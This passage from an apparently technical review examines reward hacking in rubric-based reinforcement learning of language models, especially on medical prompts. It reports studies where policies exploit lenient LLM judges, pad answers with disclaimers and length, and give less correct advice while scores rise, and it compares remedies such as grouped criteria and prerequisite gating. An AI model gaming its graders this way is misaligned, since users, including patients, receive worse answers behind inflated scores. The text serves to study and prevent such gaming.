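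The fever rubric shows how training can make both good and bad outcomes more common. Suppose the starting model gives no dosage in 80% of its answers, a correct one in 19% and a false one in 1%. The rubric gives 0.8 to answers without a dosage and 1.0 to answers with one, whether it is correct or false. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives a correct dosage in about 62% of answers and a false one in 3.2%. As β approaches 0, these shares approach 95% and 5%.

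The ratio of false to correct dosages stays at 1 to 19, so patients are better off only if the benefit of 19 correct dosages outweighs the harm of one false dosage.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies proxies that correlate with the true reward under the starting policy. It proves that the gain in true reward is at least the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from that policy. Training on this lower bound prevents the policy from becoming worse than it was at the start, but doesn't guarantee improvement, because sometimes no policy can raise the bound above zero. The bound also requires the proxy to correlate with the full true reward, and designers cannot measure that correlation if they don't know what they have left out.

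Unbounded rewards carry a further risk. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough, a policy can gain enormous proxy reward with little KL divergence from the reference policy and no increase in true utility. A bounded reward, such as a coverage score between 0 and 1, prevents this. Bounded rewards can still produce the ordinary kind of decline, as in the three-answer example, where every reward is also between 0 and 1.

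### Why early gains prove little

True quality can improve along with the proxy early in training and then fall, so early gains in both do not show that the proxy is good enough. In the effort example, the true value rises by 29% before it starts to fall. In the three-answer example, c improves until λ reaches about 1.5. The early change depends on answers the starting model commonly gives, while the final result depends on the answers with the highest proxy scores, which may have been rare at the start. Experiments with learned reward models have found the same pattern of gains followed by losses.

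*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why true reward can rise and then fall as a policy is optimized for a proxy. It represents policies as points in a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and rewards as directions. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction improves both. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and has to move along it. True reward can start to fall there only if the proxy's angle to the true reward is larger than its angle to the perpendicular to that face.

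The effort example has this geometry, with the limit of 12 units as the face. When the system reaches the limit at (5, 5, 2), the proxy is at an angle of about 66° to the true value and about 35° to the perpendicular.

Economists use the same angle to judge performance measures. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes a measure's distortion, which is its misalignment with the employer's objective, from its risk, which comes from noise. At the start of the effort example, extra effort on a, b and c raises the true value in the proportions 1 : 1 : 2 and the proxy in the proportions 1 : 1 : 0. These two directions are about 55° apart, with a cosine of 0.58.

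Suppose that a worker's efforts affect the objective and the measure in those fixed proportions, and that the cost of each task is half the square of the effort spent on it. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best possible bonus produces only a third of the attainable surplus, a fraction equal to the square of that cosine. Effort on one task does not make another more costly, so the worker puts nothing into the third task only because it earns nothing.

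If a judge makes random mistakes on a complete rubric, the scores are noisy but not distorted, and averaging over many answers reduces the effect of the mistakes. Averaging doesn't help with an omission, because every answer's score is missing the same attribute.

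## Missing criteria and judging errors told apart

Unlike random mistakes, a judge's predictable mistakes do not average out. If a judge passes any answer that sounds thorough, the policy can learn to sound thorough. The score then rises without any gain in quality, as also happens when the rubric leaves out a criterion. A developer who sees only a rising score and disappointing answers can't tell which fault is responsible.

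In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI use two comparisons to distinguish judging errors from missing criteria. They first look for judging errors by replacing the judge with better ones while keeping the same rubric. They then have the better judges work without the rubric to find criteria it omits.

### Models, data and judges

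Mahmoud and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 scientific prompts in others. They kept a further 1,391 medical and 2,201 scientific prompts for testing. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and every criterion had a positive weight.

Mahmoud and colleagues used two language models as training judges, one weak and one strong. They paired each judge with each of two subjects, which gave four main runs with the same training settings. To choose the judges, they had several candidates grade the untrained model's answers to 1,000 prompts in each subject, then compared the verdicts with the majority vote of a reference panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

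| Training judge | Subject | Agrees with panel | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

GPT-4o-mini is a realistic choice for the weak judge because it is cheap and a training run needs many verdicts. The panel, which took no part in training, graded the policy's answers with the same rubrics, weights and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between the two scores comes from differences between the judges.

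### Points for unmet criteria

A rising score under the weak judge could mean that the policy is improving, that it is exploiting the judge, or both. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore look only at what the policy has just gained. Every 25 training steps, they find the criteria that the training judge now passes but failed at the previous checkpoint, and calculate

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly passed criteria

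Suppose the judge newly passes three criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2. The exploitation rate is 30% if the whole panel rejects only the criterion with weight 3, but zero if even one panel member accepts it. Mahmoud and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because the rule is this strict.

On 300 test prompts per subject, the exploitation rate under the weak judge rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end of the medical run, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was for criteria that the whole panel considered unmet. Under the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge in medicine also began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

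The rise in the rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the rate can also rise when a policy has stopped learning. Suppose a judge wrongly passes a random 10% of 1,000 unmet criteria at each checkpoint. About 90 of these false passes will be new each time, since the judge failed 900 of the criteria at the previous checkpoint. If the policy also learns to meet 110 criteria in an early interval, 90 of the 200 new passes are false, and the exploitation rate is 45%. If it learns to meet only 10 in a late interval, 90 of the 100 new passes are false and the rate is 90%, although the judge is no worse and the policy has exploited nothing.

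But random false passes would not make the total score keep rising, as it did under GPT-4o-mini. The panel's score for the medical run rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then leveled off, while the training judge's score kept rising. HealthBench scores, graded by GPT-4.1, also suggest a real loss. The model trained under the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. (Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost 25% of its gain, but the scores they list give 19%.) The model trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316.

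*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same split with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, also trained on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On the hard subset of HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini's score for the policy climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. Nearly all the disagreements were criteria that GPT-4o-mini passed and the stronger judge rejected; the reverse never exceeded 3.1%. Training can reinforce these errors because they almost always favor the policy.

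These studies observe judges with their existing faults. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* tests cause and effect more cleanly by deliberately adding a fault to the judge. One run on HealthBench gave answers a bonus of 0.5 for praising themselves. The policy, Qwen3-4B, scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the bonus, and 36.1 after training with it. Both training runs used the same rubrics, so a fault in the judge was enough to leave the policy worse than it started. In two of the eight combinations of bias and dataset, however, the policy never began to exploit the bonus.

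Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges, including the Scale AI panel used as the standard, with human experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, an accuracy score out of 100 that counts passes and failures equally. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5.

By that measure, the strong training judge is as close to the experts as the panel is. When the two disagree, there is no reason to assume that the panel is right, so some of the 15% to 28% of new credit from the strong judge that the panel rejected may have been deserved. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger. Its disadvantage of 3 to 7 points may understate the problem, because the experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained to score well with it.

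### Three kinds of mistake

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel rejected it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the judge and the panel and wrote one sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The examples here apply the categories to the fever question.

| Kind of mistake | Share | An example |
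|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the warning signs and the reason each one matters. The answer only lists the signs. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires advice to see a doctor if the fever lasts three days. The answer says to "keep an eye on it". |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | The criterion requires the maximum daily dose. The answer discusses painkillers in general. |

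The first kind occurred even though the instructions told every judge to fail a criterion if any part of it was unmet. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that these are general weaknesses of judging by rubric. That is plausible, but the method could also have made the proportions look alike, because GPT-5.4 had to begin each sentence with "The verifier failed because it" and so could not report that the training judge was right.

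The strongest models make such mistakes too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a criterion that required a programmer to combine similar software tests. GPT-5.4, a member of the Scale AI panel, marked the criterion as met because some tests had been combined, even though others still repeated each other.

### The reversal without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with the untrained model's answers on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not.

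The disagreement was one-sided when counted prompt by prompt. These counts use the panel's majority vote and exclude the 68 prompts where either comparison was a tie.

| | Untrained model wins without the rubric | Trained model wins without the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained model wins with the rubric** | 51 | 8 |
| **Trained model wins with the rubric** | 304 | 69 |

On 304 of the 432 prompts (70%), the trained model won when the panel judged with the rubric and lost when it judged without it. The opposite happened on 8. The training judge made neither comparison, so its errors can't explain this disagreement. According to the panel, the trained model's answers met more of the listed criteria but were still worse.

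Without the rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Conciseness fell the most, but the drop in factual correctness matters more to a patient. On the judges' scale, a 5 for correctness means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four. The trained model averaged 4.00, halfway between them. Each of the three judges found that completeness rose while correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell.

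The reversal shows that the rubric failed to register a decline, but it doesn't establish that the omission caused all of it, because the judge's mistakes also shaped what the policy learned. The other runs give some idea of how much those mistakes contributed. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points after training under the weak judge and by 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. (The 0.95 differs slightly from the 1.02 in the table because this comparison used GPT-5.4 alone.) The better judge thus prevented more than half of the loss in both subjects. The remaining loss is the most that omissions could have caused in the strong-judge runs, and it may also include loss from the strong judge's own mistakes or from adding up the criteria.

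The panel had no rubric, but it was told to consider the five qualities, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This policy is sensible for medical advice, but it counts against the long answers that the trained model had learned to write. A panel with neutral instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often. The check against human experts doesn't settle this because it covered only verdicts on single criteria. The study doesn't report whether physicians would also have preferred the untrained model's answers.

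Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Their reported intervals reflect the choice of test prompts, and repeating the training might have changed the figures by more. For medicine, a later study makes a chance result unlikely. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B three times with different random seeds. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of medical pairs and another in 93.6%. In science, the same two judges preferred it in 1.2% and 90.3% of pairs, so the result there depended almost entirely on the judge. The study attributes the reversal mainly to the weighted sum, which lets minor points make up for a missed critical one.

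### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the answers got worse because the rubrics focused on what to include and covered little of what to avoid. They had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require it to avoid errors or unwanted content, accounted for 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group.

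| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Follows a style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
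| Avoids specified content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Is factually correct | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer regardless of the case, improved the most. Specific statements, which are harder to produce, improved about a third as much.

The absence criteria had little effect on the score. After weighting, the gain on presence criteria added about 13.4 points out of 100, and the decline on absence criteria took away less than 0.2. Even if the trained model had failed every absence criterion, it would have finished about 9 points ahead of the untrained model.

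The imbalance is understandable, since it is harder to foresee faults than to list facts. Half of the weight is still on specific statements, which presumably have to be true to earn credit. The missing criteria concern everything else in the answer, such as the painkiller dosage in the fever example.

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. To see whether presence criteria were connected with this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints and subtracted each prompt's own average. They did this because hard prompts have both lower scores and more errors, which would distort the correlations. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more factual claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Meeting more absence criteria was not correlated with length.

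The share of claims that were wrong was not related to how many presence criteria an answer met either (−0.01). Answers that met more of them made more statements of every kind, including false ones, like the false dosages in the fever example. A longer answer can therefore be more harmful even if the model is no less accurate per claim.

Mahmoud and colleagues rightly describe this evidence as correlational. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, and subtracting each prompt's average does not remove that shared trend. Testing the explanation would require changing the balance of the rubric and training again. They did not do this, but they list reweighting the categories and adding targeted negative criteria as next steps.

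With the rubric, the panel judged that the trained model met the factual correctness criteria slightly more often than the untrained one, at 39.1% against 36.2%. But without the rubric, the same panel rated the trained model's answers as clearly less correct. The factual correctness criteria may be narrower than their label suggests, or may apply to prompts on which the model improved. Judges working through a long checklist may also overlook false statements that they notice when asked to count errors. If so, part of what looks like a gap in the rubric is a judging error by the panel.

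Language models wrote the RubricHub rubrics, so the 90.2% figure describes only that collection. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench conversations. The trained model won with the rubric and lost without it on 33% of the prompts that had no tie, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24.

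Mahmoud and colleagues consider the smaller effects consistent with the better balance of the HealthBench rubrics. That balance could help explain why the two ways of judging disagreed less often, but not why the rating without the rubric fell less, because the HealthBench rubrics weren't used in training or for that rating. The smaller drop is more likely due to the conversations, where the trained model's answers were only 1.7 times as long as the untrained model's, compared with almost three times as long on the original prompts.

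### Credit for missing content

One kind of judging error is especially easy to mistake for a missing criterion. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) call it vacuous credit, where a judge passes a criterion although the answer lacks the information or action it requires. In their example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. A criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passes the criterion anyway.

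The amount of vacuous credit in an answer is

v = (w₁m₁e₁ + w₂m₂e₂ + … + wₖmₖeₖ) / P

Here w₁ is the weight of the first criterion, m₁ is 1 if the judge passes it, e₁ is 1 if the required content is completely absent, and P is the number of points available. The sum covers only criteria that require the answer to provide something. A partly met criterion adds nothing to v, so the measure leaves out the most common kind of mistake in the Scale AI study.

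Fan and Yoon tested how much an award depends on the required content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that met the criterion and kept the generic remarks, and the other did the reverse.

| Judge | Still passes without the required content | Still passes without generic remarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
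| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content a criterion required lowered GPT-4o-mini's pass rate by only 11 percentage points more than deleting filler did. A criterion with a weight of 5 therefore separates the two versions by about 0.6 points on average. The newer judge does better, with a difference of 25 percentage points, but it still passes most answers whose required content was deleted. These figures assume that GPT-5.5 deleted all of that content, since a judge might reasonably give credit for anything left behind.

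A criterion that the judge marks as met in every answer has the same effect on the policy as no criterion. Suppose the rubric for the stent question gives 5 points for asking where the patient lives, 3 for explaining why checkups matter, and 2 for listing symptoms that need urgent care. Answer A asks where the patient lives and explains why checkups matter. Answer B explains why checkups matter and lists the symptoms, but it only remarks that guidelines vary instead of asking where the patient lives.

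| Situation | Score of A | Score of B | Advantage of A | Advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate judge | 0.8 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Judge passes both on location | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1 | +1 |
| Rubric has no location criterion | 0.6 | 1.0 | −1 | +1 |

In the second situation, A and B both get the 5 points for location, so those points cancel when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The advantages are the same as in the third situation, where nobody wrote the criterion. Someone who saw only the trained policy would find that it had stopped asking patients where they live, and might conclude that the rubric had never included location.

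Vacuous credit is still a judging error, because a judge that made no mistakes would turn the second situation into the first. It would not change the third situation, which could be fixed by adding a location criterion. Adding one would not fix the second situation, where the rubric already has it.

The diagnosis depends on the criterion's exact wording. If it said "considers the patient's location", a judge could fairly pass the remark about regional guidelines, and the fault would be the rubric's loose wording. Fan and Yoon recognize both causes, and their method rewrites vague criteria during training and changes how the judge awards credit.

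For each criterion, their judge gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the score for that criterion, so an answer with 0.9 for satisfaction but 0 for content gets 0. Their reward also has a cap for unsupported claims anywhere in the answer and a factor that lowers the score of padded or irrelevant answers. These two terms address omissions in the rubric by penalizing faults it may not list.

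On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset, Qwen3-4B scored 10.56 after ordinary GRPO training and 13.02 with the full method. When Fan and Yoon removed the content and support scores and the cap on unsupported claims, the score fell by 1.22 points, about half of the improvement. The experiment removed a remedy for judging errors and a remedy for omissions at the same time, so it doesn't separate their effects. Each configuration was also trained only once.

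## Criteria that are listed but outweighed

A rubric can include an important criterion, and the judge can apply it correctly, but other criteria can still outweigh it. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever, and the rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, including one for explaining when the baby needs emergency care. Answer A meets that criterion and five others, so it scores 0.6. Answer B never mentions emergency care but meets eight other criteria, so it scores 0.8. Training makes B more probable even though every verdict is correct.

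The fault here lies in aggregation, the rule that combines the verdicts on separate criteria into one number. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that aggregation explains much of the harm that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributed to gaps in the rubric. If that is right, developers should change how they combine their criteria before writing more.

### Higher coverage, worse advice

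The study trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on RubricHub's medical prompts, using the usual weighted sum as the reward and no KL penalty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded answers to HealthBench conversations on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on the rubric written for each conversation, and appropriateness is the score on a separate set of 34 criteria that reflect a consensus among physicians. These criteria concern whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The policy was not trained on either the HealthBench rubrics or these criteria.

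Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. In the 8-billion-parameter version of the model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. In repeat runs of this smaller model with regular checkpoints, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

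One of the test prompts was just "My baby has a fever." The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither of the two physician criteria for the case. One requires that an emergency referral not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the parent from seeking care.

The size of the loss depends on the judge. Appropriateness also fell by more than half under GPT-5.6-luna, from 33.7 to 14.4, but only from 78.0 to 69.8 under Doubao-lite, which belongs to the same family as the training judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts match those of individual physicians almost as well as physicians match each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy score), so the larger loss it measured is credible. Scores fell under all three judges, so the direction of the change is more certain than its exact size.

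### A fixed price for every criterion

With a weighted sum, the expected reward is

E[R] = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

where p₁ is the probability that the policy's answer meets the first criterion. Raising any of these probabilities by one percentage point earns a fixed amount, the criterion's share of the total weight, no matter how hard the improvement is.

A rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria might include one for the correct triage decision (how urgently the patient needs care) and one for a reminder to drink fluids. A policy raises its average score by 0.017 if it goes from giving the reminder in 50% of its answers to 100%, but by only 0.003 if it goes from 20% correct triage decisions to 30%, which also takes clinical reasoning that a small model may not have. GRPO adds to this imbalance because it can reinforce only what appears in the sampled answers. If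 none of the eight answers in a group makes the right triage decision, that criterion has no effect on the update.

The study also edited answers before any training and found that merely naming a relevant item raised the reward, as this argument predicts.

Fixed criterion weights help explain which criteria a policy learns first, but are less useful for explaining why its advice gets worse. Once every answer includes the reminder, the reminder no longer affects training, and the policy can gain only from harder criteria. The triage advice gets worse only if the added material interferes with it, for instance by burying it under two thousand characters of other text.

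### Length, weights and the KL penalty

The trained model's answers are almost four times as long as the original ones, so length is an obvious possible explanation. The study tested this and several others without changing the text of the criteria.

| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
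| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, β = 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| Weighted sum, β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Cutting the answers by 42% hardly changed appropriateness, which rules out a simple penalty per character. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so a reader could still miss a referral in them.

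The KL penalty did little at β = 0.01 except reduce coverage. At β = 0.04 it prevented more than four fifths of the loss in appropriateness. The study's explanation is that the policy had nearly stopped learning, which is slightly too harsh because the policy still kept about a third of the gain in coverage. A developer who cared mainly about safe advice might accept the smaller gain.

The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that important criteria are simply outweighed came from changing the weights. The study tripled the weight of every criterion tagged as critical, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalized needless tests, but appropriateness did not improve. The study attributes this to each criterion still earning its points independently of the others. Alternatively, the decline may have been in qualities that none of the criteria described, in which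 case no choice of weights could have helped.

The training data itself seems sound. When the study fine-tuned the same model to imitate answers released with RubricHub, without reinforcement learning, appropriateness rose to 66.3. Each of those answers was the best of six by rubric score, so mild selection on a rubric need not do harm. However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the aggregation rule, because imitating finished answers also differs in other ways from searching for new ways to score.

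### Criteria that must hold together

The remedy in the study is a method called ProRubric. A language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five dimensions that follow the phases of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and planning tests. It does so once, before training. An answer then earns a dimension's points only if it meets every criterion in that dimension:

dₖ = product of qᵢ over all criteria i in dimension k

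R = (W₁d₁ + W₂d₂ + … + W_K·d_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K)

Here qᵢ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, K is the number of dimensions, and Wₖ is the combined weight of the criteria in dimension k. For a penalty criterion, compliance means avoiding the fault. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the gain from improving on one of them is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / total weight) · product of pⱼ over the other criteria j in dimension k

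In the fever rubric with ten one-point criteria, suppose that three of them form a dimension.

| Criterion | How often the policy meets it | Gain rate, weighted sum | Gain rate, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains when to seek emergency care | 20% | 0.10 | 0.216 |
| Lists warning signs | 80% | 0.10 | 0.054 |
| Reminds the parent to offer fluids | 90% | 0.10 | 0.048 |

Grouping doubles the reward for improving on the hard criterion and halves the reward for improving on the easy ones. Within a dimension, the reward for improving on a criterion is inversely proportional to how often the policy already meets it. If the policy never explained when to seek emergency care, meeting the other two criteria would earn no reward.

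The drawback is that the policy gets less feedback. All three criteria hold together in 14.4% of answers, so 29% of groups of eight contain no answer that earns the dimension. If the policy explained emergency care in only 2% of answers, 89% of groups would contain none. Merging each whole rubric into one dimension caused the same problem in the study: in about two thirds of the groups, every answer received the same reward.

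| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single dimension | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the original criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. The individual runs scored 31.9, 33.9 and 38.8, so the exact fraction is uncertain. In the larger model, the same change raised appropriateness from 29.5 to about 40.9.

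The full method also rewrites each group of criteria as a short description and adds a failure clause, which names a condition that voids the dimension whatever else the answer contains. In one training prompt, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. ProRubric turned that prompt's 32 criteria into four dimensions, and the one for recognizing an emergency fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent. With a weighted sum, an answer could offset a deduction by meeting other criteria, but nothing else in the dimension can restore points that a failure clause removes.

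ProRubric scored 36.8 with the smaller model and 45.8 with the larger one, both about 17 points below the untrained models. It still adds up scores across dimensions, so a policy can still earn points by covering more of them. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters. It worked much better with a mild KL penalty. At β = 0.01, it scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, compared with 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. At β = 0.04, its lead in appropriateness was 4.3 points, short of the 5-point threshold the study had set in advance.

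However, the judging changes even though the criteria keep their wording. In the training software, the judge receives a group of criteria with an instruction that all of them must hold, and returns one verdict, whereas the formula multiplies separate verdicts. Judging several requirements together may catch a buried referral that would be missed when checking 30 items one by one. The single overall score, which did as well as ProRubric, leaves even more room for this effect. Partial credit did nearly as well, so a strict all-or-nothing rule is not essential. Multiplying the original verdicts would show how much of the recovery comes from aggregation alone.

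### How strict the rule should be

Other researchers have tried to stop easy criteria from compensating for essential ones, with mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) proposes a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. But one mistaken verdict can then reduce a good answer's reward to zero.

*Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared strict rules with plain sums on six benchmarks. Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7 with a rule-based veto, 54.0 with a rule centered on the lowest-scoring criterion, and 58.0 with an equally weighted sum. The strict rules also did worse for the other two models. These results show that a rule against compensation can lower performance overall. They don't contradict ProRubric's results, because the benchmarks mostly measure general quality and not whether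 a medical answer gets its main decision right.

Huang and colleagues prefer to address this by changing the weights during training. They estimate how fully the best-rewarded answers in a group already meet each criterion, call that share P, and multiply the criterion's weight by approximately (1 − P)². A criterion with P = 0.9 keeps 1% of its weight and one with P = 0.3 keeps 49%, before rescaling restores the total. Qwen3-8B averaged 60.0 with this rule. In the medical experiments, the fixed new weights did not help the weighted sum, perhaps partly because they were not based on what the policy had already learned.

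A softer way to link criteria comes from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. Their method treats some criteria as prerequisites for others. An answer should earn little for using evidence, for example, if its facts are wrong. With a single prerequisite, the adjusted credit is

p(child) · [p(parent) + (1 − p(parent)) · λ]

where λ is the share of credit that survives when the prerequisite fails. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for using evidence but only 0.1 for factual grounding, and λ is 0.2. The credit falls from 0.9 to about 0.25. A hard gate would cut it to zero.

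Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks when trained with this rule, 66.4 with the plain sum, and 64.0 with the hard gate. Random links between criteria gave no improvement. In a blind comparison, people preferred the new method's answers to the plain sum's in 72.9% of pairs, excluding ties.

Lv and colleagues also tried writing the prerequisites into the criteria and adding up the points as usual. This produced a little more than half of the improvement, averaged over two models. A criterion such as "uses evidence" can therefore be both too loosely worded and too easily added to the total, and fixing either problem helps.

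### Where the decline is small or absent

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare them, it scored their answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones.

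| Subject | Change with the weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved when models were trained on the same kind of weighted sum, without a KL penalty. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, they almost never preferred the untrained model's writing. In dialogue, they preferred the trained model in most of the decided pairs, even though its score on the four criteria had dropped. A weighted sum therefore does not by itself make answers worse overall. The study leaves open why writing improved, but suggests that policies trained on writing may integrate new material into the text instead of appending it.

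In science, the fall was mostly in the criterion about unhelpful or repeated material, and the trained model handled the main request about as well as before. ProRubric recovered 7.5 points on average. Grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 in the run that tested it, and using an overall score or rewording each criterion separately recovered at most 3.2. Most of ProRubric's benefit in science therefore came from combining grouping with newly written descriptions, rather than from changing the aggregation alone.

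The science rubrics also differ in form. They have about 7.5 criteria per question, some with negative weights, while the other rubrics have 27 to 32 positively weighted ones. Four subjects are too few to tell whether the subject or the form of the rubric explains the different results.

Users sometimes want breadth. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that rewards wide coverage, the plain sum outscored ProRubric, 62.9 to 61.1.

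### A falling dimension inside a rising total

The ProRubric results leave some doubt about whether the training rubrics included the qualities that declined. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) examine listed criteria directly. They trained Qwen3-4B on chat prompts from RubricHub and had GPT-5.4 sort every criterion into one of five dimensions: instruction following, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style, and safety. The total score kept rising during training, but the score for communication style stagnated.

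Because the dimensions overlap, a general improvement can hide a loss in one of them. Xia and colleagues therefore apply Cholesky whitening, which puts the dimensions in a fixed order and removes from each one whatever the earlier ones can predict by linear regression. For two standardized scores v₁ and v₂ with correlation ρ, the whitened second score is

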